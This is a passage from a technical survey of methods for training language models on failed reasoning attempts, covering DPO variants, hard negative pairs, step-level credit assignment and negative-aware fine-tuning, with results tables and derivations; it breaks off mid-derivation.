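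The likelihood term in Iterative RPO counteracts displacement because its gradient does not shrink during training. For a winner of 100 tokens, the gradient on the log-probability has size α/100, or 0.01 when α = 1. The DPO term's gradient starts at 0.05 but falls to 0.0007 once the gap between the solutions reaches 50, so nearly all the remaining training makes the winner more likely.

This doesn't always raise the winner's likelihood. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used a similar term and measured the implied rewards after training. The term kept the winners' rewards between −0.072 and +0.052 while the losers' fell to −14.2, so the gap came almost entirely from suppressing the losers. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) found a similar pattern late in ordinary DPO training. It argues that a relative margin is the wrong target for reasoning, where a correct solution should become likely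 in its own right.

Other remedies change the data or the loss. In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the drop, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals more than the SFT term did. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence behind DPO with a different measure of distance. Under DPO, 35.57% of the winners that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in every pass up to the fourth, compared with 1.64% under the new loss. In another setting the figures were 99.63% and 4.21%. In *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, Lan (2026) reweights the loser using a prior estimate of its quality, to avoid suppressing a reply almost as good as the winner. That concern applies more to chat, where Lan mainly tested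 the method, than to answers a checker has marked wrong.

### Which failure to pair

Avoiding similar pairs seems to conflict with another common recommendation, to pair the correct solution with the most convincing failure. The argument for convincing failures is based on how the DPO gradient weights each pair. Every pair starts with a weight of one half, but the model quickly learns to separate a sound solution from a garbled one, and that pair's weight then falls until it contributes little. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) argues that pairing the best of many samples with a random loser produces such easy pairs, which teach surface features instead of reasoning. It also shows that if the checker makes mistakes, drawing more samples raises the share of false positives among the newly added winners.

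Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tested how much the plausibility of a wrong answer matters. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on questions with correct answers and another on questions with wrong answers. They chose among multiple-choice options by subtracting the second copy's log-likelihood from the first's. With Mistral-7B, accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 60.0% before training, 66.3% with the first copy alone and 81.2% with both. Most of the improvement came from increasing the wrong examples from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 points. Doubling the correct examples added less than one point on average.

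They then compared three kinds of wrong answer. Near misses were options from the same question, such as "salt water" when the question asked which substance is a compound. Irrelevant answers came from other science questions, and unrelated ones, such as "is playing the piano", came from another benchmark. Near misses worked best, though even unrelated answers brought accuracy to about 70%. Training on correct answers alone barely lowered the likelihood of plausible wrong ones, much as fine-tuning on winners failed to suppress the losers in the GSM8K experiment.

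This is only indirect evidence about failed samples. The wrong answers were a few words long and came from the benchmarks, not from the model. The copies also trained separately, so no update raised the probability of one answer while lowering that of another, and the combined copies can't easily generate text. Part of the gain may come from recognising how benchmarks word their wrong options, which wouldn't help a model write a solution.

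Lu, Zhu and Yu (2025), in *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, made the comparison using DPO on full mathematics solutions. An automatic grader scored solutions on six kinds of error, including missing steps, contradictions and faulty algebra. They selected roughly 10,000 pairs from a pool of about 600,000 solutions. In each pair, the rejected solution was moderately wrong and had a clear logical or structural flaw. For example, one rejected solution correctly calculates a discounted price of $10.80 but then subtracts the original $12 from a $20 bill. The control used random pairs of correct and wrong solutions. The table gives accuracy in percent for three models with 1.5 billion parameters.

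| | MATH: before | Random pairs | Hard pairs | GSM8K: before | Random pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 55.3 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| The same, fine-tuned on mathematics | 65.2 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 76.3 | 77.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | 76.2 | 75.3 | 77.7 | 83.4 | 84.0 | 86.2 |

Random pairs lowered MATH accuracy for every model, while hard pairs raised it. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to noisy labels, such as false positives among the preferred samples and rejected samples that are correct up to a single mistake. Likelihood displacement is another possible cause, because the loss had no likelihood term. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of choosing different failures, because only the hard pairs were individually weighted. The pool also came largely from a seven-billion-parameter model, so many of the failures were not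 the trained model's own.

Choosing near misses may conflict less than it seems with the advice to avoid similar pairs. The CHES score compares a model's internal vectors, and edit distance did not predict displacement, so two solutions with similar wording need not cause much displacement. A reasonable compromise would be to choose near misses but discard pairs with high CHES scores. Giving both solutions the same opening steps, so that they differ only from the point of the error, also sharpens the contrast.

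### Failures written on purpose

If convincing failures are rare among a model's samples, another model can produce them. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write solutions that look sound but end in a wrong answer. The training reversed the usual reward. A well-formatted solution with a wrong answer earned 1 point, plus bonuses for high scores from a reward model and from a language model that judged the reasoning. A correct answer earned only the judge's bonus, and broken formatting earned −1.

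They then used DPO to train three models that had already been through reinforcement learning. The preferred responses were each model's own correct solutions, and the rejected responses were either ordinary failed samples or the plausible failures. They tested the resulting models on seven benchmarks, five in mathematics and two in science. The published averages divide the sum of the seven scores by eight, so the table gives corrected averages.

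| | After reinforcement learning | DPO with sampled failures | DPO with plausible failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Training on sampled failures made all three models worse. Training on failures written to be plausible improved them by 0.3 to 0.6 points, less than the 2.03% in the paper's abstract. The 7B model's overall gain would disappear without ARC, where its score rose from 85.7% to 90.4%. Its score on AIME 2024 also rose, from 11.0% to 14.7%, but that competition has only 30 problems, and its scores on three of the other benchmarks fell. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using ordinary failures in preference pairs with plain DPO than for writing plausible ones. Sampled failures might still work with a different loss, because the DPO loss here lacked the likelihood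 term that made the difference between success and failure in Iterative RPO.

Made-up failures contain different mistakes from sampled ones. Di and colleagues had a language model classify the errors, and found that sampled failures mostly contained faulty logic, while made-up ones more often relied on a wrong fact, theorem or definition. The model being trained may rarely make those mistakes itself. Two of the three models also trained on failures written by a different model, and such off-policy failures carry the greatest risk of squeezing. Sampled failures show what the model actually gets wrong, and how often. Made-up failures require training a reward model and a generator first, but they remain available for problems that the model nearly always solves, where Iterative RPO ran out of losing responses.

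### Penalties without failed samples

Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, go further and use neither pairs nor a checker. The model writes one solution to each problem, and then an instruction that would encourage flawed reasoning on it, such as to act as a careless reasoner. Two frozen copies of the original model assign probabilities to every token of the solution. One copy receives only the problem, and the other also receives the bad instruction. For the token at position t, the difference between the two probabilities sets the strength of the penalty:

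$$G_t = \max\big(0,\; p_{\text{neg}} - p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

If the instruction raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, G is 0.4. If a comma goes from 0.990 to 0.991, G is only 0.001, so ordinary grammar is nearly exempt. With p_θ as the current model's probability for the token, the loss is

$$L_t = \frac{G_t}{2 - p_\theta} + \alpha K_t, \qquad K_t = p_{\text{ref}}\,(\log p_{\text{ref}} - \log p_\theta)$$

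Lowering p_θ reduces the first term, which can never exceed G_t, so the term avoids the unlimited penalties that make pushing down log-probabilities risky. The second term, with α = 0.01, keeps the model near its starting point. Without it, training collapsed partway through.

Pei and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on MATH problems without their answers. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.3 points for the 1.7B model, 7.5 for the 4B and 6.0 for the 8B. The 4B model went from 23.8% to 35.8% on AIME 2024. The best competing method at that size, which rewards a model for its own confidence, gained 1.3 points. None of the competing methods used failures labelled by a checker, so the results don't show whether the method beats preference pairs or GRPO with known answers.

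The model also probably doesn't learn to avoid specific flaws. Replacing the bad instruction with an irrelevant Wikipedia article worked nearly as well, and an unrelated article has no information about mistakes in a solution. Training may instead discourage tokens that any distraction makes more likely. Training also made the 4B model reconsider its work more often, with words such as "wait" rising from 3.6 to 7.5 per response on three competition sets. The main results come from Qwen3's non-thinking mode, where the model does not write out a long train of thought before answering, so the extra checking may have helped more than it would in thinking mode.

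### Pairs in recent training recipes

Developers of general-purpose models still use DPO, but often for qualities that a checker can't measure. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 100,000 pairs for writing, instruction following and safety. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers sampled several responses from their own model, had a judge model score them, mostly for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 10, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. They discarded pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep the model from learning to prefer responses based on length.

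More specialised recipes, such as that of *Q-Reflector*, use pairs based on right and wrong answers. *Q-Reflector* notes that a correct verdict may still come with a poor explanation, which is another case of the false-positive problem. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains models for logical reasoning that a program can check, compared DPO with SFT on shared datasets and found that DPO mostly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve. The DPO and SFT versions of the four-billion-parameter model had 7,213 problems in common that each solved at least once, while 25 were solved only by DPO and 8 only by SFT. In the 27-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the rate of verified correct answers by 4.6 percentage points, but the share of problems solved on all four tries by only 1.2.

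## Finding the step where a failed solution goes wrong

A wrong final answer doesn't show which step went wrong, so a penalty on the whole solution also falls on its correct steps. This matters more for longer solutions. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark the first error in long failed solutions to math problems, and more than 60% of these errors came after the fiftieth step.

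### The value of a step

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to divide the blame. The value of a step, Vᵢ, is the chance that the model reaches the correct answer if it continues from the end of step i. V₀ is the chance before the first step, which is the success rate on the problem. The advantage of a step is the change it makes:

$$A_i = V_i - V_{i-1}$$

In an invented problem, 40% of a class of 30 children walk to school, half of the others take the bus, and the question is how many take the bus. The correct answer is 9. Suppose the model's success rate is 75% and one of its failures has these four steps:

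| Step | Value after it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 40% of 30 is 12, so 12 children walk. | 0.8 | +0.05 |
| 2. The other 18 make up 60% of the class. | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 3. Half of 60% is 30%, so 30% of the 18 take the bus. | 0 | −0.7 |
| 4. 30% of 18 is 5.4, so about 5 take the bus. | 0 | 0 |

Step 3 is the one to penalise, because it takes a percentage of the wrong total and the model never corrects the error. Step 2 is true but makes that mistake a little more likely. The arithmetic in step 4 is correct, and the chance of reaching the right answer was already zero after step 3.

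The four advantages add up to −0.75. For any solution, the step advantages add up to its final result, 1 or 0, minus the problem's success rate. GRPO computes the same number before dividing by the standard deviation, but it applies the whole amount to every token. Step advantages split the total among the steps according to how much each one changed the chance of success.

A step in a failed solution can have a positive advantage. Suppose the proportions among the eight pencil solutions match the model's exact probabilities, and both correct solutions take the standard route. Seven of the eight reach the full price of $12, and two of those seven end correctly, so the value there is 0.29. Five of the seven go on to work out the $3 discount, which raises the value to 0.40. Three of those five then stop and answer 3. Training should make the discount step more likely and stopping there less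 likely, but a penalty on the whole solution makes both less likely.

### The first pit

Researchers usually estimate the chance of reaching a correct answer from each step by sampling several continuations after it and counting how many the checker accepts. In *Self-Explore*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) used this method to find what they call the first pit, the earliest step from which none of four continuations reaches the correct answer. They discard failed solutions that have no such step.

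They then build a preference pair around the pit. The problem and all the steps before the pit become the prompt. The rejected text is the pit alone, and the preferred text is a correct continuation from the same point. In the bus problem, the prompt would include steps 1 and 2, the rejected text would be step 3, and the preferred text might be "Half of the 18 is 9, so 9 children take the bus."

The shared steps are part of the prompt, and the DPO loss compares only what comes after it. The pair also leaves out every step after the pit, because later steps may follow correctly from the mistake, as step 4 does, and penalising them could make the model less coherent.

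Hwang and colleagues compared several kinds of pair on DeepSeek-Math-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Preferred text | Rejected text | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole correct solution | Whole failed solution | 74.8 | 34.9 |
| Correct continuation | The pit and everything after it | 75.9 | 36.8 |
| First step of a correct continuation | The pit | 75.7 | 35.8 |
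| Correct continuation | The pit | 78.5 | 37.7 |

Starting the correct and failed solutions from the same point improved results on both benchmarks. Not penalizing the steps after the error added another 2.6 points on GSM8K and 0.9 on MATH. Showing the model how to finish the solution, rather than just the next correct step, also helped.

A pit is a point where the model gets stuck, which need not be an error. If the model succeeds from a step 30% of the time, four continuations will all fail 24% of the time (0.7⁴), making the step look like a pit. More continuations reduce these false alarms. On MATH, increasing the number of continuations from 4 to 32 moved Mistral-7B's average pit from step 1.9 to step 3.1, but accuracy did not improve (17.5% with 4 and 17.1% with 32). Hwang and colleagues suggest that a step the model rarely recovers from may be worth avoiding even when it is correct.

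False alarms are a bigger problem on hard questions. If the model's success rate is 5% and a correct first step doesn't raise it, all four continuations from that step will fail 81% of the time, and the method will reject the step. This may partly explain why the average gain over plain supervised fine-tuning across three models was 11.6 points on GSM8K but only 2.9 on MATH.

A stronger model does not necessarily produce better pairs. In a smaller test with 5,800 pairs, Mistral-7B reached 68.5% on GSM8K with its own continuations and 66.8% with continuations from DeepSeek-Math, which is better at mathematics. It reached 69.1% when GPT-4 identified the wrong step and wrote the rest of the solution. Hwang and colleagues think DPO works best when the preferred text is close to what the model being trained would write itself.

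The method also reduced variety. With up to 100 samples per MATH problem, the model trained on pits found a correct solution to fewer problems than either the model from filtering or the one from plain fine-tuning.

### Per-step DPO and its theory

*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of why step-level pairs help. In its method, per-step DPO, a fine-tuned model writes eight failed solutions to each problem, then five continuations from each step of each failure. A step's value depends on whether any of its five continuations is correct, and the first step with the lowest value is called the first pit. The method cuts the failed solution off after that step and pairs it with a correct solution.

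Counting any success among five means measuring the value of a stronger policy, which makes five attempts and keeps the best. If one continuation succeeds with probability q, five succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^5$$

A step with q = 0.3 has a value of 0.83 under this rule. Most recoverable steps have values close to 1, so the estimates are less noisy and unrecoverable steps are easier to identify.

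Setlur and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the method is equivalent to a known form of reinforcement learning. In this version, both texts in a pair share the same opening steps and differ in the next one. Both candidate steps come from the fine-tuned model, π_sft. The label is random, and the probability of preferring one candidate is the logistic function of its advantage minus the other's. The best model under the DPO loss is then also the best model under

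$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i e^{A_i/\beta}\,\log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big]$$

where yᵢ is step i of a solution sampled from π_sft. This is advantage-weighted reinforcement learning. It resembles the loss used in filtering, except that every step has its own weight, where filtering gives a whole solution a weight of 1 or 0.

The proof reuses the derivation of DPO, with the advantage in place of the reward and a partial solution in place of the problem. Both objectives have the same optimum:

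$$\pi^*(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \propto \pi_{\text{sft}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\; e^{A_i/\beta}$$

In the bus problem, the value after step 2 is 0.7. Suppose the model has two possible next steps, a correct one with probability 0.7 that always leads to the right answer and the mistaken one with probability 0.3. Their advantages are +0.3 and −0.7. With β = 0.3, the setting for GSM8K, the odds of the correct step are multiplied by e^(1/0.3), or about 28, and its probability rises from 0.70 to 0.985. If every possible next step has the same value, all the advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change.

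The practical version leaves out much of this. It doesn't compute advantages or use them to choose pairs, and it uses one low-value step from each failure. Its value estimates are binary. It also pairs the shortened failure with a correct solution that may have a different opening. When the openings differ, they don't cancel in the DPO loss, so training may still penalise some good opening steps. The theorem explains why the method might work, but it doesn't guarantee that the practical version will.

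### Eight times the data

Setlur and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH, along with solutions. They then fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama2-7B on increasing amounts of this synthetic data and measured how efficiently each training method used it.

Training DeepSeek-Math-7B on its own solutions, filtered to keep only the correct ones, worked as well as ordinary fine-tuning on about twice as many synthetic problems. This is partly because a model's own solutions are easier for it to learn. Even with only one solution per problem, training on self-written solutions beat training on those from GPT-4 and Gemini by more than a point.

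Per-step DPO improved accuracy about as much as using eight times the data, and accuracy kept improving as the number of problems grew. Ordinary DPO, which paired whole correct and failed solutions, did no better than supervised fine-tuning, even with a tuned β. Choosing pairs with the greatest edit distance helped somewhat but did not match per-step pairs.

The factor of eight translates into a modest gain in accuracy, because accuracy improves slowly with more synthetic data. The error rate fell roughly as D^(−0.15) on GSM8K and D^(−0.05) on MATH, where D is the amount of data. By those formulas, eight times the data removes about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. Doubling the data removes about 10% and 3%. The factor also compares only the number of problems and leaves out computation, although per-step DPO needs far more sampling than fine-tuning.

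Ordinary DPO may also be a weak baseline, since Setlur and colleagues don't report a version with the likelihood term from Iterative RPO. Their results are good evidence that step-level pairs beat ordinary DPO and filtering, but part of the advantage over whole-solution pairs might disappear with a better loss.

### Spurious steps in accepted solutions

Step values can also reveal bad steps in solutions that the checker accepts. In one example from Setlur and colleagues, Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet and receives more from her family. The model's solution doubles the price to $200 for no reason, then halves the original $100 and reaches the correct answer. The doubling step has a low advantage because the model often goes wrong after writing it.

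To test how much such steps matter, the researchers added more of them to correct solutions. They collected steps that usually led to wrong answers and inserted them at random points, leaving the final answers correct. A model trained on these solutions did worse than the model that had written the originals and often produced more steps of the same kind. Per-step DPO then raised its accuracy by more than 6 points.

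Spurious steps may also explain why filtering can stop working as the amount of data grows. When the number of correct solutions increased from 10,000 to 50,000 for the same 8,000 or 16,000 problems, accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K it eventually fell.

A fuller version of per-step DPO uses low-value steps from both correct and failed solutions as rejected text. On MATH, this gave a lower error rate at every data size than using steps from failed solutions alone.

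The method can't find a bad habit that still gives correct answers on the training problems. Setlur and colleagues showed this with a small GPT-2 model and a puzzle in which two paths lead away from a central point. The model has to write the path to a given endpoint. Only the first move requires looking ahead, since the model can copy the rest from the puzzle. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to memorise the first moves in the training puzzles, which didn't help with new ones.

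Per-step DPO sharply reduced test errors when it started early in fine-tuning, before the model had memorised the puzzles. It did not help when it started late, because the memorised first moves by then led to correct answers on the training puzzles, so they had high values and training did not change them. It is therefore better to collect failures before a model has overfitted. In their mathematics experiments, the researchers sampled training solutions from models that had made only two passes through the data.

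### The cost of continuations

If a problem has eight failed solutions of six steps each, sampling five continuations from each step requires 8 × 6 × 5 = 240 continuations. Continuations from later steps are shorter, so this is about as much text as 100 full solutions. This amount of computation is manageable for grade-school problems. In the Self-Explore experiments with Mistral-7B, finding the pits took 2.7 of 41.2 GPU hours, while DPO training took 20.

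When the reasoning is long, with 100 steps in each failed solution, the same procedure needs 4,000 continuations, about as much text as 2,000 full solutions. Yang, Bai and colleagues say this takes too much computation to be practical. Most later methods therefore have a model read the failed solution and label its steps.

### Judging steps in long solutions

In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) first tested whether failed solutions contain anything worth learning. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Base on 19,000 solutions with correct answers and another on 19,000 with wrong answers, using the same problems for both. The solutions came from an open dataset of output from DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The table gives accuracy in percent on two years of the AIME competition.

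| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for comparison | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| Fine-tuned on wrong answers | 41.7 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 52.8 | 39.4 |

Training on solutions with wrong answers gave most of the benefit of training on correct ones. But the solutions came from a much stronger model, and the 14-billion-parameter model probably learned a lot from its habits, such as checking results and trying alternatives. A model that imitates its own failures has no such habits to pick up, so this result provides little evidence about self-training.

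Long failed solutions often alternate between correct and incorrect reasoning, so the idea of a single wrong step after which nothing matters doesn't fit them well. One solution in the paper adds up the multiples of 7 between 100 and 200. It correctly finds 14 terms but miscalculates 105 + 196 as 299, which leads to a total of 2,093. It then adds the terms one by one and gets the correct total of 2,107, but later returns to 2,093 as its final answer.

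BCPG-NSA labels every step of a failed solution. The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, wrote 32 solutions to each of 2,069 problems, which produced 14,896 failures. A text-segmentation model divided these into steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then judged each step, counting it as wrong if it built on an earlier error and as correct if it fixed the error or began a new approach. A step-level verifier also scored the steps, and a step was labeled correct only if both Claude and the verifier judged it correct.

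Training gives each token in a solution with reward r a weight of

$$\beta\,(r - \bar r)$$

where r̄ is the average reward for the problem. The coefficient β is 1 everywhere except in the correct steps of failed solutions, where the researchers usually set it to 0.5. (It has no connection with the β in DPO.) With a success rate of 25%, tokens in the wrong steps of a failure get a weight of −0.25, and tokens in its correct steps get −0.125. At β = 0 training ignores the correct steps, and a negative β rewards them. Another term keeps the model close to its starting point.

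| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.6 | 49.6 | 91.8 | 52.4 | 66.1 |
| Filtering | 62.9 | 50.8 | 92.2 | 52.7 | 64.6 |
| DPO | 69.8 | 49.0 | 92.9 | 51.6 | 65.8 |
| Same penalty for every step | 70.5 | 52.0 | 94.0 | 53.3 | 67.4 |
| BCPG-NSA | 72.2 | 54.4 | 93.4 | 53.8 | 68.5 |

Filtering out failed solutions made this model worse on average, perhaps because it had already learned from better solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Using the failures with a uniform penalty added 2.8 points over filtering, and step labels added 1.0 more, so most of the gain came from using the failures at all.

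The labels didn't have to be very accurate. Of the 118 million tokens in the failures, Claude marked 65 million as correct, the verifier marked 38 million, and both marked 26 million. Average accuracy on the two AIME sets was 62.8% with Claude's labels, 63.1% with the verifier's, and 63.3% with the tokens they agreed on, compared with 61.3% for the uniform penalty. Rewarding the correct steps at β = −0.5 still beat the uniform penalty, though performance declined as β became more negative. A second round of sampling and training raised the AIME average from 63.3% to 63.9%.

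### Models that find their own mistakes

BCPG-NSA depends on a stronger model as judge. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SRPO, a method in which the model being trained finds its own mistakes. The model writes a solution in numbered steps. If the answer is wrong, the model rereads the solution and identifies the first incorrect step. It then goes back to just before that step and writes four new continuations. Training compares these four with one another, as GRPO does, and updates the model only on the new text. The rest of the batch is four more solutions written from scratch.

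Let p be the share of points at which a better next step would noticeably improve the model's chances. According to the paper's theory, a method that restarts only from those points needs p² times as many samples as one that restarts at random, so at p = 0.1 it needs a hundredth as many. This assumes a perfect test for such points, but the model's own judgement is far from perfect. Claude Opus 4.5 checked the restart points on coding problems and found that about half came after the first mistake. From points before the mistake, at least one of the four continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% from points after it.

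On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, SRPO reached the same pass rates two to three times faster than GRPO or random restarts. Training and testing used the same problems with different unit tests, so this measures speed of learning more than generalisation. The researchers also trained two models on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten benchmarks. SRPO had the best score on seven with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and on six with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. But on olympiad problems, the Qwen model scored 25.5% after SRPO, compared with 25.0% after GRPO and 26.0% before training. Its largest gains were on science questions, where results varied widely between runs. In physics, for example, it scored 45.5%, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points over three runs.

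Going back to just before a mistake may not be enough on very hard problems. Yang, Bai and colleagues collected 334 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed to solve in 128 tries each. They gave the model a reference solution and had it find the first error in its own attempt and write a single replacement step. They measured how often continuations from different points succeeded.

| Starting point | Success rate | Problems solved at least once in 32 tries |
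|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.10% | 40 |
| Just before the error | 0.07% | 31 |
| Just after the error | 0.07% | 29 |
| After the replacement step | 1.56% | 80 |
| After a replacement written without the reference | 0.17% | 47 |

Removing the error made almost no difference because the model nearly always failed from that point anyway, so the error's advantage was close to zero. Sampling a few continuations could not have found it, and penalising it would not have shown the model what to write instead. The replacement step raised the success rate about twentyfold, but most of that gain depended on a reference solution, which self-training with only a checker doesn't provide.

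InT fine-tunes the model on the correct opening of each failed solution, followed by a replacement for the step that went wrong, and then applies GRPO. After this fine-tuning, the model solved 202 of 235 problems at least once. Leaving out the opening reduced that number to 162. Adding the rest of a successful solution reduced it to 111, which the researchers attribute to the model generating less varied continuations.

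After fine-tuning on the InT examples and then GRPO, the model averaged 34.9% on four olympiad-level benchmarks, compared with 32.0% for GRPO alone and 25.1% before training. The paper reports a larger lead over GRPO alone, 33.7% to 28.3%, because its average also includes the score on the training problems. Fine-tuning on the reference solutions before GRPO lowered the average to 21.2%. Those solutions were unlike the model's own writing, which made up most of the InT examples.

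### Step credit in longer tasks

Several papers from late 2026 apply the same idea to agents, which act over many steps by using software or moving through a simulated environment. *My FAULT* (2026) has the model diagnose its own failed attempts and uses the diagnosis to divide the penalty among the steps. In a test of where penalties fall, a separate language model read 300 failed attempts and marked the earliest step in each whose correction would probably have led to success. GRPO's penalties matched these marks little better than chance. GiGPO, which compares attempts that pass through the same situation, usually put its largest penalty several steps after the marked one.

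Step labels are most useful when every attempt in a group fails, because GRPO then gets no training signal from the outcomes. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) trains on text-based household tasks and uses a model to estimate whether each action made progress. In one group of eight failed attempts at a task with a potato, the model gave high scores to opening the fridge and picking up the potato, and scores near zero to actions that did nothing.

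The gain from step credit is clearest when the scores stay the same and only the way they are applied changes. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a model to write software tests that expose a bug and predict the correct output. When the researchers combined the step scores into one number for the whole attempt, at most 25.2% of the tests did both. Applying each score only to its own step raised this to 27.7%.

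## Negative-aware fine-tuning

Like filtering, negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT) needs only a checker's label for each whole solution. It doesn't need step labels, which require either many continuations or a model that can judge reasoning. *NFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) derives a loss that uses maximum likelihood, the principle behind ordinary SFT, to train on failed solutions without teaching the model to write them.

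### A model as a mixture

Let π_old be the model that wrote the samples for a problem, and p its success rate. Its correct solutions follow one distribution, π⁺, and its wrong ones follow another, π⁻. Sampling from the model is the same as drawing from π⁺ with probability p and from π⁻ otherwise:

$$\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) = p\,\pi^+(y \mid x) + (1-p)\,\pi^-(y \mid x)$$

Suppose that the eight pencil solutions reflect the model's exact probabilities, and treat each final answer as a single item. The three distributions are then:

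| Answer | π_old | π⁺ | π⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (correct) | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 27 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.167 |

Filtering trains the new model, π_θ, to match π⁺ by imitating samples from it. The mixture offers a second way to reach the same target. If π_θ takes the place of π⁺ in the equation, the wrong answers must follow

$$\pi^-_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) - p\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{1-p}$$

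Chen and colleagues call this the implicit negative policy. Computing it takes only the new model's probability for a solution, the old model's probability (stored at sampling time) and an estimate of the success rate, so it doesn't require a second network.

Training then raises the probability of the failures under π⁻_θ. This lowers their probability under π_θ, because π_θ has a minus sign in the formula.

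The new and old models start out identical, so π⁻_θ initially gives the answer 3 a probability of 0.375. Half of the failures end in 3, so the best fit raises this to 0.5. The probability of 3 under π_θ must then be (0.375 − 0.75 × 0.5)/0.25 = 0, and the probabilities of 12 and 27 also fall to zero. The correct answer never appears among the failures, so the best fit gives it a probability of zero under π⁻_θ and therefore 0.25/0.25 = 1 under π_θ, even though training used no correct samples.

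Chen and colleagues prove that fitting π⁻_θ to the failures by maximum likelihood makes π_θ equal to π⁺, provided that data is unlimited, the model can represent any distribution, and the success rate is known exactly and lies strictly between 0 and 1. Likelihood is highest when the fitted distribution equals the one that produced the data, so π⁻_θ equals π⁻. The only π_θ that then satisfies the mixture equation is π⁺.

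Unlimited data is a strong assumption here. The pencil problem has only three wrong answers, but almost every written solution to a real problem is different, and we can't tell from a few failures which of the unsampled solutions are correct. NFT therefore trains on the correct samples too.

### The loss

Let R be the ratio of a solution's new probability to its old one, π_θ(y|x)/π_old(y|x). The loss is

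$$L = \begin{cases} -\log R & \text{for a correct solution} \\[4pt] -\log \dfrac{1 - pR}{1 - p} & \text{for a failure} \end{cases}$$

The first line is the SFT loss minus a constant, so it has the same gradient. The second is the SFT loss for π⁻_θ minus the same constant.

If a failed pencil solution becomes 20% more likely, R is 1.2 and the fraction is (1 − 0.25 × 1.2)/0.75, or about 0.93, for a loss of 0.07. If its probability halves instead, the fraction is 1.17 and the loss is −0.15. Even at a probability of zero, the loss only falls to −0.29, so suppressing one failure can reduce the loss only by a limited amount, unlike with a direct penalty on the log-probability, which has no such limit.

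The penalty also weakens as the failure becomes less likely. The loss pushes the failure's log-probability down with strength pR/(1 − pR), which is 0.33 at the start and 0.03 once the failure has become ten times less likely. This reduces the danger of squeezing, which comes from repeatedly penalising answers the model has almost stopped giving.

The formula fails when R reaches 1/p, or 4 in the pencil problem, because the logarithm's argument is then zero. The ratio for a whole solution can reach this limit quickly because it is the product of the ratios of its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 0.2% more likely, R is already about 7.4. Chen and colleagues avoid this by giving each token its own ratio and adding up the token losses.

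The theorem doesn't cover this version. For a token in the middle of a solution, the mixture equation holds when p is replaced by the chance of success from that point, which is the value of the steps so far. NFT uses p for every token, so it penalises the sound steps before a fatal mistake, and it penalises the tokens after the mistake as much as the mistake itself. With the true values, those later tokens would get no penalty, because the chance of success there is already zero.

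On an easy problem, a single token can still exceed the limit on R, which is only 1.11 at a success rate of 90%. NFT therefore sets a minimum ε for the fraction but still lets the gradient through, which caps the extra penalty on a failure that becomes more likely. With ε near zero, the penalty can become very large, and Chen and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy. In their main runs they set ε to 1, so the 0.93 in the example counts as 1. These runs therefore omit the derivation's harsher penalty on failures that become more likely.

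### Why the update matches GRPO

GRPO starts from rewards instead. As *Part I* (2025) explains, it does without the second network that some reinforcement learning methods train to predict rewards. Its weight for sample i, with reward rᵢ, is the sample's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The two possible advantages are

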